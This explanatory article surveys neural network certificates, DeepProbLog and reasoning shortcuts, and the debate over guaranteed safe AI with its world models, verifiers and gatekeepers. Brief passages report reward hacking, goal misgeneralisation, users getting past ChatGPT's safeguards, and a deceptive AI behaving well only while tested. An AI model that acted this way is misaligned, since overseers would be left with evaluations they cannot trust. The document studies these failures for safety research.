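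When chance affects the system, V cannot be certain to fall at every step. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues at ISTA, a research institute near Vienna, used *supermartingales* in the same kind of loop. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Suppose V is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least 200 in every unsafe state. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 200. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games without borrowing has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding £200. This bound covers the whole future, unlike the shield's limits, which apply step by step.

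Mirco Giacobbe, who co-wrote the 2020 work and later moved to Birmingham, has helped extend the idea. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) deals with systems under continuous random disturbances, such as a pendulum that a neural network balances upright. The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the pendulum avoids forbidden states, reaches a target region and stays there. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies certificates to chip designs, with 194 test problems. A certificate covers runs of any length, while chip engineers often check only a limited number of steps because a full search takes too long.

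The systems are still small. One set of control problems in the 2026 competition had states of two to six numbers and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The best tools settled all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six. In another set, about a drone moving in two dimensions with a six-number state, the top two tools settled all 80 problems. Each added dimension of the state makes checking harder because a certificate has to hold everywhere. A checker that divided each dimension into 100 parts would have to examine 10,000 cells for a two-number state and a trillion for a six-number state. Better methods avoid most of this work, but its growth remains a problem.

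The verifier also needs the system's equations. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) explains that the learner needs only samples of the model's behaviour, while the solver relies on full knowledge of the model. For the drone, the equations were a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that network and not directly to the drone.

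### Language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition came from Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues in Britain. One of their two tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. The other concerns medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then assigns it to one of two classes. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with typing errors, different words or new phrasing, and found the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contained them all. Verifiers check whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right class.

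The leading tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662, even though the researchers had trained the classifier to resist such changes. A refutation may not matter in practice, because the counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. Someone may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where a proof does not apply. Neither result covers the language model that produced the 30 numbers.

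In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues in Munich worked on a complete language model, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 124 million parameters. They tested whether the model would still predict the same next token (a word or part of a word) after small changes to the numbers that represent each token. For 45 of 50 texts, they certified that the predicted token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. For 20 of the 50, they certified that it stayed ahead of every other token in the full vocabulary of about 50,000.

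These certificates fall short of proof because part of the error bound is an estimate from sampling, which the researchers doubled as a safety margin. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases, on this model and a smaller one, and found none, but such a search can't rule them out. The certificates also cover only tiny changes, which the researchers estimate reach at most 7% of the way to the nearest different token. The certified region therefore contains no text except the original, so nobody could exploit a change that small by typing something else.

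The largest language model they examined was a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. For this model, they certified only an internal property, namely which token a part of the second layer attends to most. They succeeded in 41% of cases, and each text took about 45 minutes. Even GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters.

### Proofs from interpretability

All these tools treat a network as arbitrary arithmetic. If interpretability researchers can identify the algorithm a network implements, a proof that uses their findings might be much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The Alignment Research Center in Berkeley funded the work, and a programme in Cambridge, England, brought part of the team together.

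Researchers trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Examining the parameters showed that the model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, so the largest gets the most attention, and the model then copies whatever it attends to.

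The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all inputs, which is a much broader property than robustness around one example. There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The proofs that need less computation assume that whatever the explanation leaves out always has the worst possible effect.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
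|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that larger numbers attract more attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| As above, but with a cruder way of adding up the errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses a mathematical property of this type of model: if it answers correctly on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on inputs that mix them. The proof takes about four million times less computation than testing every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

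Of the 102 proof strategies the researchers tried, the shorter ones generally used more of the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the limit was usually tighter when the explanation fitted the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to judge explanations found by other methods, since a good explanation should give a tight limit with a short proof. Interpretability researchers often have to rely on examples and experiments, so an independent test would be useful even if the proofs never worked for large models.

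Proofs built from explanations of how a network works may not scale to larger networks. Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". An explanation always leaves some noise, and a proof has to assume the worst about how the noise in one part affects the next. If an error of 0.001 could triple at each of ten layers, the proof would have to allow for an error of 59, even if the errors nearly cancel in practice. The researchers met this problem with a single layer, when they tried to simplify four matrices separately, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise cancels. They suggest that one solution is to estimate typical behaviour instead of proving the worst case, but this would give up the guarantee.

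Zhang and colleagues in Munich studied two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier interpretability work had labelled as detectors of repeated words. (An attention head is a unit that determines which earlier tokens to use.) On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they checked whether each head would keep its main target under tiny changes. One head provably did so in every sentence, and the other in only 1.7% of cases. These first-layer certificates do not depend on sampling. In the unchanged sentences, the first head had picked out the repeated name in all 60 and the second in only 36, so the group overstates its case when it presents the difference as invisible to ordinary inspection.

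In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a network of GPT-2's size to make proofs about it easier. He removed a component that is hard to verify and replaced an attention head with a short, readable program. He then proved that a small circuit inside the network chooses the right closing quotation mark, single or double, for each of 1,280 fixed prompts, and that small changes to its final internal state do not alter the choice. The proofs took 67 seconds. For a very similar task with brackets, no small circuit gave exact results, and he had to keep all 144 attention heads. He concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The DARPA researchers behind the hacker-resistant drones had given much the same advice about ordinary software.

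## Experiments that combine neural networks with logic and probability

Somani rebuilt part of a network so that he could prove something about it. Neurosymbolic researchers build the whole system that way, using a neural network for perception and explicit rules for the decision. This works as intended only if the network learns to recognise the things the rules mention.

### Facts with probabilities

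Conditioning a probabilistic program means revising its probabilities after an observation, as with the detector that reported a train. ProbLog, the Leuven extension of Prolog, does this for logic programs. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a burglar alarm. A burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, independently of each other, and either one sets off the alarm. If the alarm rings, Mary hears it with probability 0.5, and if she hears it, she calls.

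ProbLog adds up the probabilities of the combinations of facts in which Mary calls. The alarm stays silent with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it rings with probability 0.28 and Mary calls with probability 0.14. A burglary followed by a call has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If Mary calls, the probability of a burglary is therefore 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36.

The meaning of this program is clear because it has only finitely many combinations. Other languages let a program draw real numbers, or even a whole function, at random. Standard probability theory begins by fixing which sets of outcomes have a probability. Aumann's 1961 result implies that, for functions from numbers to numbers, no choice of such sets guarantees that applying a random function to a number gives a result with well-defined probabilities. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and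 colleagues, 2017) solves this with *quasi-Borel spaces*, which start from random draws instead of sets. Each space X comes with a collection of permitted draws, each of which turns a random real number into an element of X. A function from X to Y is acceptable if it turns every permitted draw from X into a permitted draw from Y. A random function is itself a permitted draw if applying it to permitted random inputs always gives permitted results, so the definition ensures that random functions can be applied. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) explains that the new theory agrees with standard probability theory for ordinary spaces such as the real numbers.

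### Learning digits from their sums

DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities. In its best-known test, the system receives two images of handwritten digits and must output their sum. The training examples are labelled with the correct sum but not with the individual digits. The network assigns each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and a one-line rule states that the answer is the sum of the two digits.

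Suppose the network gives the first digit as 3 (probability 0.9) or 5 (0.1), and the second as 4 (0.8) or 2 (0.2). Two readings add up to 7:

P(sum = 7) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

If 7 is the correct sum, the error is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. It would be zero if the probability were 1. DeepProbLog then calculates how the 0.74 depends on each of the network's outputs. A small increase in the probability of 3 raises the probability of 7 by 0.8 times that amount, while the same increase for 5 raises it by only 0.2 times. Training therefore shifts probability from 5 to 3 by adjusting the network's weights with the usual methods for training neural networks.

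This is conditioning again. Given that the sum is 7, the digits are 3 and 4 with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. Each training step moves the network's 0.9 for the 3 and its 0.8 for the 4 towards 0.97, even though the training data doesn't label the individual digits.

But if the network had started with the opposite preference, 0.9 for 5 and 0.8 for 2, the same label would have strengthened the wrong reading. Only examples in which these digits appear in different sums can correct that error.

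Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that had to choose among the 19 possible sums of two digits shown as images. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. A better baseline, which processed the two images separately, came closer to DeepProbLog but did not match it. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because the errors accumulate.

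In another test, the researchers wrote a sorting program but left the network to learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 perfectly. An earlier system trained on lists of four scored only 21% on lists of 64. On arithmetic problems written in English, both systems scored 96% to 97%. DeepProbLog also learned a game with coins and coloured balls from only 256 training examples, and then got all 64 test cases right.

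In the digit and sorting tests, the researchers had already written most of the solution as rules. The results show that correct rules can greatly reduce the training data needed, which is useful where someone knows the rules.

The calculation can be slow. Training the sorting program to perfect accuracy took 11 seconds with lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six. Two three-digit numbers have a million possible readings, and each further digit multiplies that by ten. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026), explains that calculating the exact sum is in general as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. ProbLog reduces the work by compiling the formula into a circuit that calculates repeated parts only once, and newer systems use approximations.

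The amount of data needed can also grow quickly with the number of digits a rule covers. The overview reports a theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth that, for suitable rules about k digits, a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/εᵏ is enough to reduce the error on single digits to ε. Halving the error may then take four times as many examples with two digits and 32 times as many with five. The theorem gives an upper limit, so real systems may need fewer.

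### Rules as penalties

Logic Tensor Networks avoid the large sum. Garcez and Serafini's original paper, *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), treats approximate satisfaction of the rules as something to learn. Training penalises the network when a rule's degree of truth, from 0 to 1, is low. For a rule that should hold in all of n cases, with degrees of truth u₁ to uₙ, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives this formula:

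truth = 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

The rule that a car stops if there is a pedestrian might have degrees of truth of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 in four scenes. The rule's overall score is 0.8 with p = 1 and 0.6 with p = 2, because a higher p gives more weight to the worst cases. With either value, a serious violation in one scene only lowers the score, and training can trade it off against improvements elsewhere.

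DeepProbLog guarantees that its outputs obey the rules, because it gives every answer that breaks them a probability of exactly zero. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, chose it for a driving task because their other two methods, Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss, lacked this guarantee. The Semantic Loss is a probability-based penalty applied only during training. The 2025 overview says in one passage that Logic Tensor Networks may break the rules, but in another it lists them among the methods that always comply. The first claim is safer to rely on, because these networks grade truth on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best score need not correspond to any solution in which every statement is simply true or false.

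DeepProbLog guarantees that the answer follows from the concepts the network predicts. If the network predicts with near certainty that the road ahead is empty, the car will drive on and still comply with the rule, even if there is a pedestrian in front of it.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* that the reasoning of neural networks was nowhere close to that of logical systems. Language models have since made this argument outdated, as they did TAILOR's. The case for neurosymbolic systems now rests more on their ability to follow rules and their use of concepts that people can inspect, though reasoning shortcuts could undermine the claim about concepts.

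Suppose a network sees images of two bits, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every label right and every concept wrong:

| Bits shown | Bits the network reports | Correct label | Label from the reported bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
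| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are all the possible cases, so more data would not help. Nothing in training favors the correct reading, because both have zero error.

Marconato and colleagues worked out how many such solutions a task has. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports for it, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. If each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label, then

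number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

With two bits, 00 and 11 both have the label 0, so the network can report either pair for each of them, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The pairs 01 and 10 also give 4, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 mappings. One is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If one network has to read each bit separately, it can only keep each bit as it is, swap 0 and 1, always report 0, or always report 1. The constant answers give wrong labels, so the swap is the only shortcut left.

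In the unrestricted case, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the number of mappings by Mᴹ. For a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, three combinations mean stop (a pedestrian, a red light, or both) and one means go. This gives 3³ = 27 mappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. The formula counts only shortcuts that always report the same concepts for the same input. If at least two error-free mappings exist, there are also infinitely many mixtures of them.

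A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops correctly, so a shortcut does no harm if only the stopping decision matters. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians. The car's explanation of why it stopped would also be wrong. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be wrong too, because "pedestrian" in the proof means whatever the network labels as one.

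### How often shortcuts occur

For each method and task, Marconato and colleagues trained models until 30 of them predicted the labels almost perfectly. The training data covered every combination of concepts. On the exclusive-or of three bits, every one of these models had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models had learned one.

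When the researchers made the models process each bit or digit separately, the shares all fell to zero. In the addition task, pairs of equal digits have different sums (0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2), so a network that reads both images in the same way must recognize every digit correctly to get these sums right. In the three-bit task, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere would change the label, so a shared network can't use that shortcut. It could still use it with two bits, so processing each bit separately doesn't always rule out shortcuts.

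Separate processing was no longer enough when the researchers left out most of the data. They trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then exchange even and odd digits, because sums such as 12 arise from both kinds of pair. The researchers tried three remedies:

- *Reconstruction* trains a second network to redraw the image from the reported concepts, so that two different digits cannot share a concept.
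- An *entropy* term encourages the network to use all the concepts equally often.
- *Concept labels* tell the network the correct digit for some of the images.

The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums | Logic Tensor Networks: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
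| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

With the entropy term alone, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but misidentified nearly all the digits. The remedies worked only in combination. The Semantic Loss was harder to fix, and its best score for digits was 61.5. Reconstruction doesn't prevent a network from swapping two digits, because the network can still tell them apart and redraw both.

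Another remedy is to train on two tasks at once. In a separate experiment, DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on digits when trained only on sums, 37.6 when trained only on products and 99.8 when trained on both. Even two tasks do not always rule out wrong readings of the digits. If the training data consist of the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), a network that exchanges 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets every sum and product right, because order affects neither. The 2025 overview incorrectly claims that only the correct reading fits these data. A further pair, such as (5, 2), would rule out the exchange.

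Real images are harder. On a collection of driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A rival system with concept labels and a simple linear layer in place of the logic scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts. The logic did not make the system more accurate on this task, but it did guarantee that the car's actions would be consistent with the rules, for example that it would never decide to stop and move forward at once.

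### Counting shortcuts before training

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of adjustable tasks with standard measures of the quality of learned concepts. In the paper's experiments, neither neurosymbolic nor purely neural models reliably learned good concepts.

One of its tools, countrss, estimates how many shortcuts a task has before anyone trains a model. It translates the conditions on α into a logical formula and counts the solutions with an approximate counting program. This applies automated reasoning to the learning task instead of the finished network. The tool assumes that the network processes each concept separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

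Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask only whether any shortcut exists. Their procedure is sound, so if it reports that the rules allow only the intended reading, that report is correct. They trace shortcuts to symmetries, which are exchanges of concept values that leave all the rules satisfied. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) corrects part of this framework and examines when symmetries explain the alternative solutions. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also propose a remedy, which is to tie each network output to exactly one logical statement. This significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks.

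Concept labels are effective but laborious to produce, so other researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. The 2025 overview describes a method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia in which the network compares each image with a few labelled examples of every concept. If the concepts form clearly separate clusters, one labelled example of each can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything. On the driving scenes, neither this method nor full labelling removed all the shortcuts.

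A system can also learn to identify which of its concepts are unreliable. The bears method trains five to ten networks and pushes them towards different shortcuts. One network may mistake pedestrians for red lights while another mistakes red lights for pedestrians, but all of them classify green lights the same way. Their averaged predictions are therefore uncertain about exactly the concepts that need human labels.

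A single standard network cannot express this uncertainty, because it treats the concepts as independent. For an image of the bits 1 and 0, a system that accounts for the swap should give probability 0.5 each to (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it treats the bits as independent and gives each a 0.5 probability of being 1, all four pairs get 0.25, and half of the probability goes to pairs with the wrong label. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that this problem affects most such systems. Their 2026 alternative, a diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, matches or improves on bears with only one network.

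### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Alignment researchers study related failures. One is reward hacking, as when the cleaning robot switches off its camera. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained with a correct reward learns a goal that fits the training situations but is wrong in others. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

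These failures differ in several ways, but they all occur because a system can score perfectly on the measure used in training without having learned what its designers wanted.

| | Reward hacking | Goal misgeneralisation | Reasoning shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | the reward | the learned goal | the meaning of the learned concepts |
| Behaviour in training | high reward, job not done | as intended | as intended |
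| When harm appears | possibly at once | in new situations | in new situations, or when people reuse or rely on the concepts |
| Would training on every situation help? | no, if the reward stays wrong | yes, in principle | only if the rule leaves one reading |

A shortcut caused by missing data closely resembles goal misgeneralisation. A network trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can misread the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right, but it will then answer 7 for 4 + 2. More varied examples would fix this, just as coins in different places would have helped the game-playing agent.

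The swapped bits have no such counterpart. Their label is correct in every possible situation, so the error matters only to someone who uses the bits for another purpose or wants to know what the network detected. Reward hacking resembles reasoning shortcuts even less, because it arises when designers specify the wrong objective, whereas a reasoning shortcut can occur even when the rule, the labels and the data are all correct.

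Neurosymbolic researchers can count the wrong solutions in advance because they have an explicit rule and a complete list of concepts. Alignment researchers have no such list of a language model's possible goals, so they have to look for wrong goals through experiments.

The two literatures have little visible contact. The 2025 overview discusses shortcuts in ordinary machine learning, the philosophy of symbols, and causal models, but mentions neither reward hacking nor goal misgeneralisation. This is surprising because its section on reinforcement learning describes a very similar case. An agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door, and it can confuse the two objects without losing any reward. The confusion causes harm only when the agent applies its concepts to other tasks. In the other direction, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the coin experiment both predate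 the 2023 theory, so they could not have cited it.

Language models may bring the subjects closer together. In 2025 work cited in the overview, Stein and colleagues prompted language models to name the concepts in a task and write a program that used them. Some of the programs were highly accurate even though the concepts did not mean what their names suggested. The counting formula doesn't yet apply to such cases, because the model generates the rule as well as the concepts.

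## Guaranteed safe AI as a proposal and as a British public programme

A group of researchers proposed guaranteed safe AI in 2024. It applies a division of labour like that of neurosymbolic systems to much more capable AI. The AI may suggest any plan, but may carry it out only after a separate program has shown that the plan meets a safety specification.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) traces its origins to the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple discovered how similar their plans were. Dalrymple worked for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, and Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were at Oxford, but 13 of the 17 authors list North American affiliations. Britain's larger contribution is the £59 million that ARIA has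 put behind a programme based on the idea.

### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI plans which power stations will run over the next hour. The world model describes how demand may change and how hot each power line gets under a given load. The safety specification might be that the chance of any line overheating is at most one in a million. The verifier tries to show that the AI's plan stays within this limit in the world model. If the verifier succeeds, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise a simpler backup controller runs the grid.

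With W for the set of world models that the engineers consider possible, and δ for the permitted risk, the verifier has to show that

P_w(the plan violates the specification) ≤ δ, for every w in W

The set W is needed because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers know from records how often a generator fails, so each model can include the probability of a failure. But they may have no basis for estimating how likely a large factory is to switch on its furnaces at six o'clock. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. In that case W includes models of both possibilities, and the plan has to be safe enough in each.

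The verifier checks the plan, so people don't need to understand the AI that produced it, just as they don't need to trust the network that generates a neural certificate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also say that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally as decided through public deliberation. The world model should include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, cover more possibilities than can actually occur. Including every relevant effect is the hardest condition to meet, and most of the later dispute is about it.

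### Levels of rigour

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | people judge by intuition | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
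| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | tests with randomised details |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | automatic search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, also using the system's internal states |
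| 6 | | hand-written and comprehensive | would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | as level 6, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | also calculates how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The level crossing with six states would score roughly 3 for its model, which experts can audit completely, 3 for its rule, which is narrow and hand-written, and 10 for its proof, which fits on half a page.

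Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Yet their definition also accepts a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited computing, which is what levels 6 and 7 provide. An engineer who stops such a calculation after a week doesn't know how far the answer is from the truth, so a "guaranteed safe" system may offer less assurance than its name suggests. Specifications at level 4 rely on neural networks to recognise things such as pedestrians, so reasoning shortcuts can undermine them.

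### The argument and its premises

The case for the framework has five premises:

1. Some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power stations, so their developers should have to meet standards at least as strict.
2. Testing alone cannot meet such standards.
3. A guarantee about events in the world, and not just about a system's output, needs an explicit world model.
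4. Researchers can build good enough world models, specifications and verifiers, with help from AI.
5. The resulting systems can compete with AI that has no guarantees.

The critics mostly accept the call for strict standards. On testing, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also discuss an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That inference is a little generous, because a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The record also loses its value if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A deceptive AI might also recognise a test and behave well only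 during it.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI use bridges as their historical example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with calculations, safety margins and inspections, so the example supports quantitative theory in general more than it supports formal proof.

The guarantee requires a world model because it covers the effects of an AI's actions. A program can check that a prescription is below a set number of milligrams, but whether the dose is harmful depends on the patient. The paper also mentions the alternative of using interpretability tools to extract a readable strategy from the network and then proving things about that strategy. It predicts that a world model will be easier to write, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess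 well, but it leaves the question to experiment.

Whether anyone can build a good enough world model is the premise most in dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that engineers can include the model's own unreliability in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof will meet its specification in the real world over n steps with probability at least

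(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 this is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours. One remedy they suggest is to approve an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because the AI's model may be inside a network that nobody can audit. A verifier's model must also be good enough for every plan it approves, while an attacker needs only enough accuracy for one.

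On competitiveness, they expect high costs at first and lower costs later, because developers could reuse a specification and verification method for each new system, whereas they would have to repeat tests.

The paper's eight examples range widely in difficulty. One is translating a program from C to Rust, a safer language, where the main requirement is that both versions do the same thing. Another is an agent that designs ways to stabilise the climate. A third is a medical agent whose world model is "a model of the human body", which nobody has in anything like the necessary detail.

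### Provably safe and guaranteed safe

Some of the criticism is really about an earlier and bolder paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). It argues that building AI that provably satisfies human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence, and that this will soon be technically feasible. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that he uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible, however clever the AI is.

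The 2024 framework permits much weaker guarantees, including upper limits on the probability of harm, and recommends using them alongside other measures, including testing. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* therefore treats provable safety as one strategy within the broader family. When a critic wrote that supporters were promising failure rates of zero, Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the framework does not rely on a zero failure rate, because the specification can contain probabilities.

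The confusion is understandable, however, because Tegmark and Steve Omohundro co-wrote the framework, and models derived from the laws of physics are level 4 on its scale. The abstract argues for "the necessity of this approach", but the discussion concedes that there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee.

### Weights and world models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, speaking for himself and not his employer, he supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. Even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Tools that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact also reach conclusions about a different network from the one people actually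 run.

The research on GPT-2 supports his view, since the certificates for that much smaller model covered only changes too small to turn one text into another. Omohundro largely agrees about such models. In the discussion below *Provably Safe AI*, his side replies that the plan does not require verifying them. The AI must write a program or a simple controller, together with a proof that it is safe, and a *gatekeeper* lets it act only if the proof is valid. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-checkable software of this kind can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, companies have a reason not to use the gatekeeper even though it works.

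His main objection is that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend that effort on listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, as Fetzer had argued in 1988. For example, engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof did not cover the landing or a faulty transistor.

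Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, replied to both critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be vague, but if the temperature does stay below 50, every proof that uses only this limit remains valid.

The level crossing shows both the strength and the weakness of this answer. If engineers assume that the gate takes at most 2.5 time units to close, instead of exactly 2, it is still down before the train arrives and the proof still works. To allow for the frozen gate, they must assume up to 4 units, and the proof fails. The failed proof reveals the danger before an accident does, but only because the engineers thought of frost. In less predictable settings, limits wide enough to cover what actually happens may be too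 wide to prove anything useful. Hatfield-Dodds expects this to be the usual outcome.

Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and hands control to a backup controller if they diverge. In one design, the verifier only has to show that, a couple of steps ahead, the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but remarks that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need one. That is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks.

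### DNA and persuasion

Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably could not produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds called this a demand for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson noted that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro answered that he never wanted a program to work out which sequences are harmless. In his proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse all others. Others in the debate also said that the critics had attacked a much broader property than the one proposed. Proving this narrower property is realistic, at least for the machine's software, which only has to compare a sequence with a list. But all the biological knowledge is in the list, and scientists who need a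 new sequence have to wait for the board.

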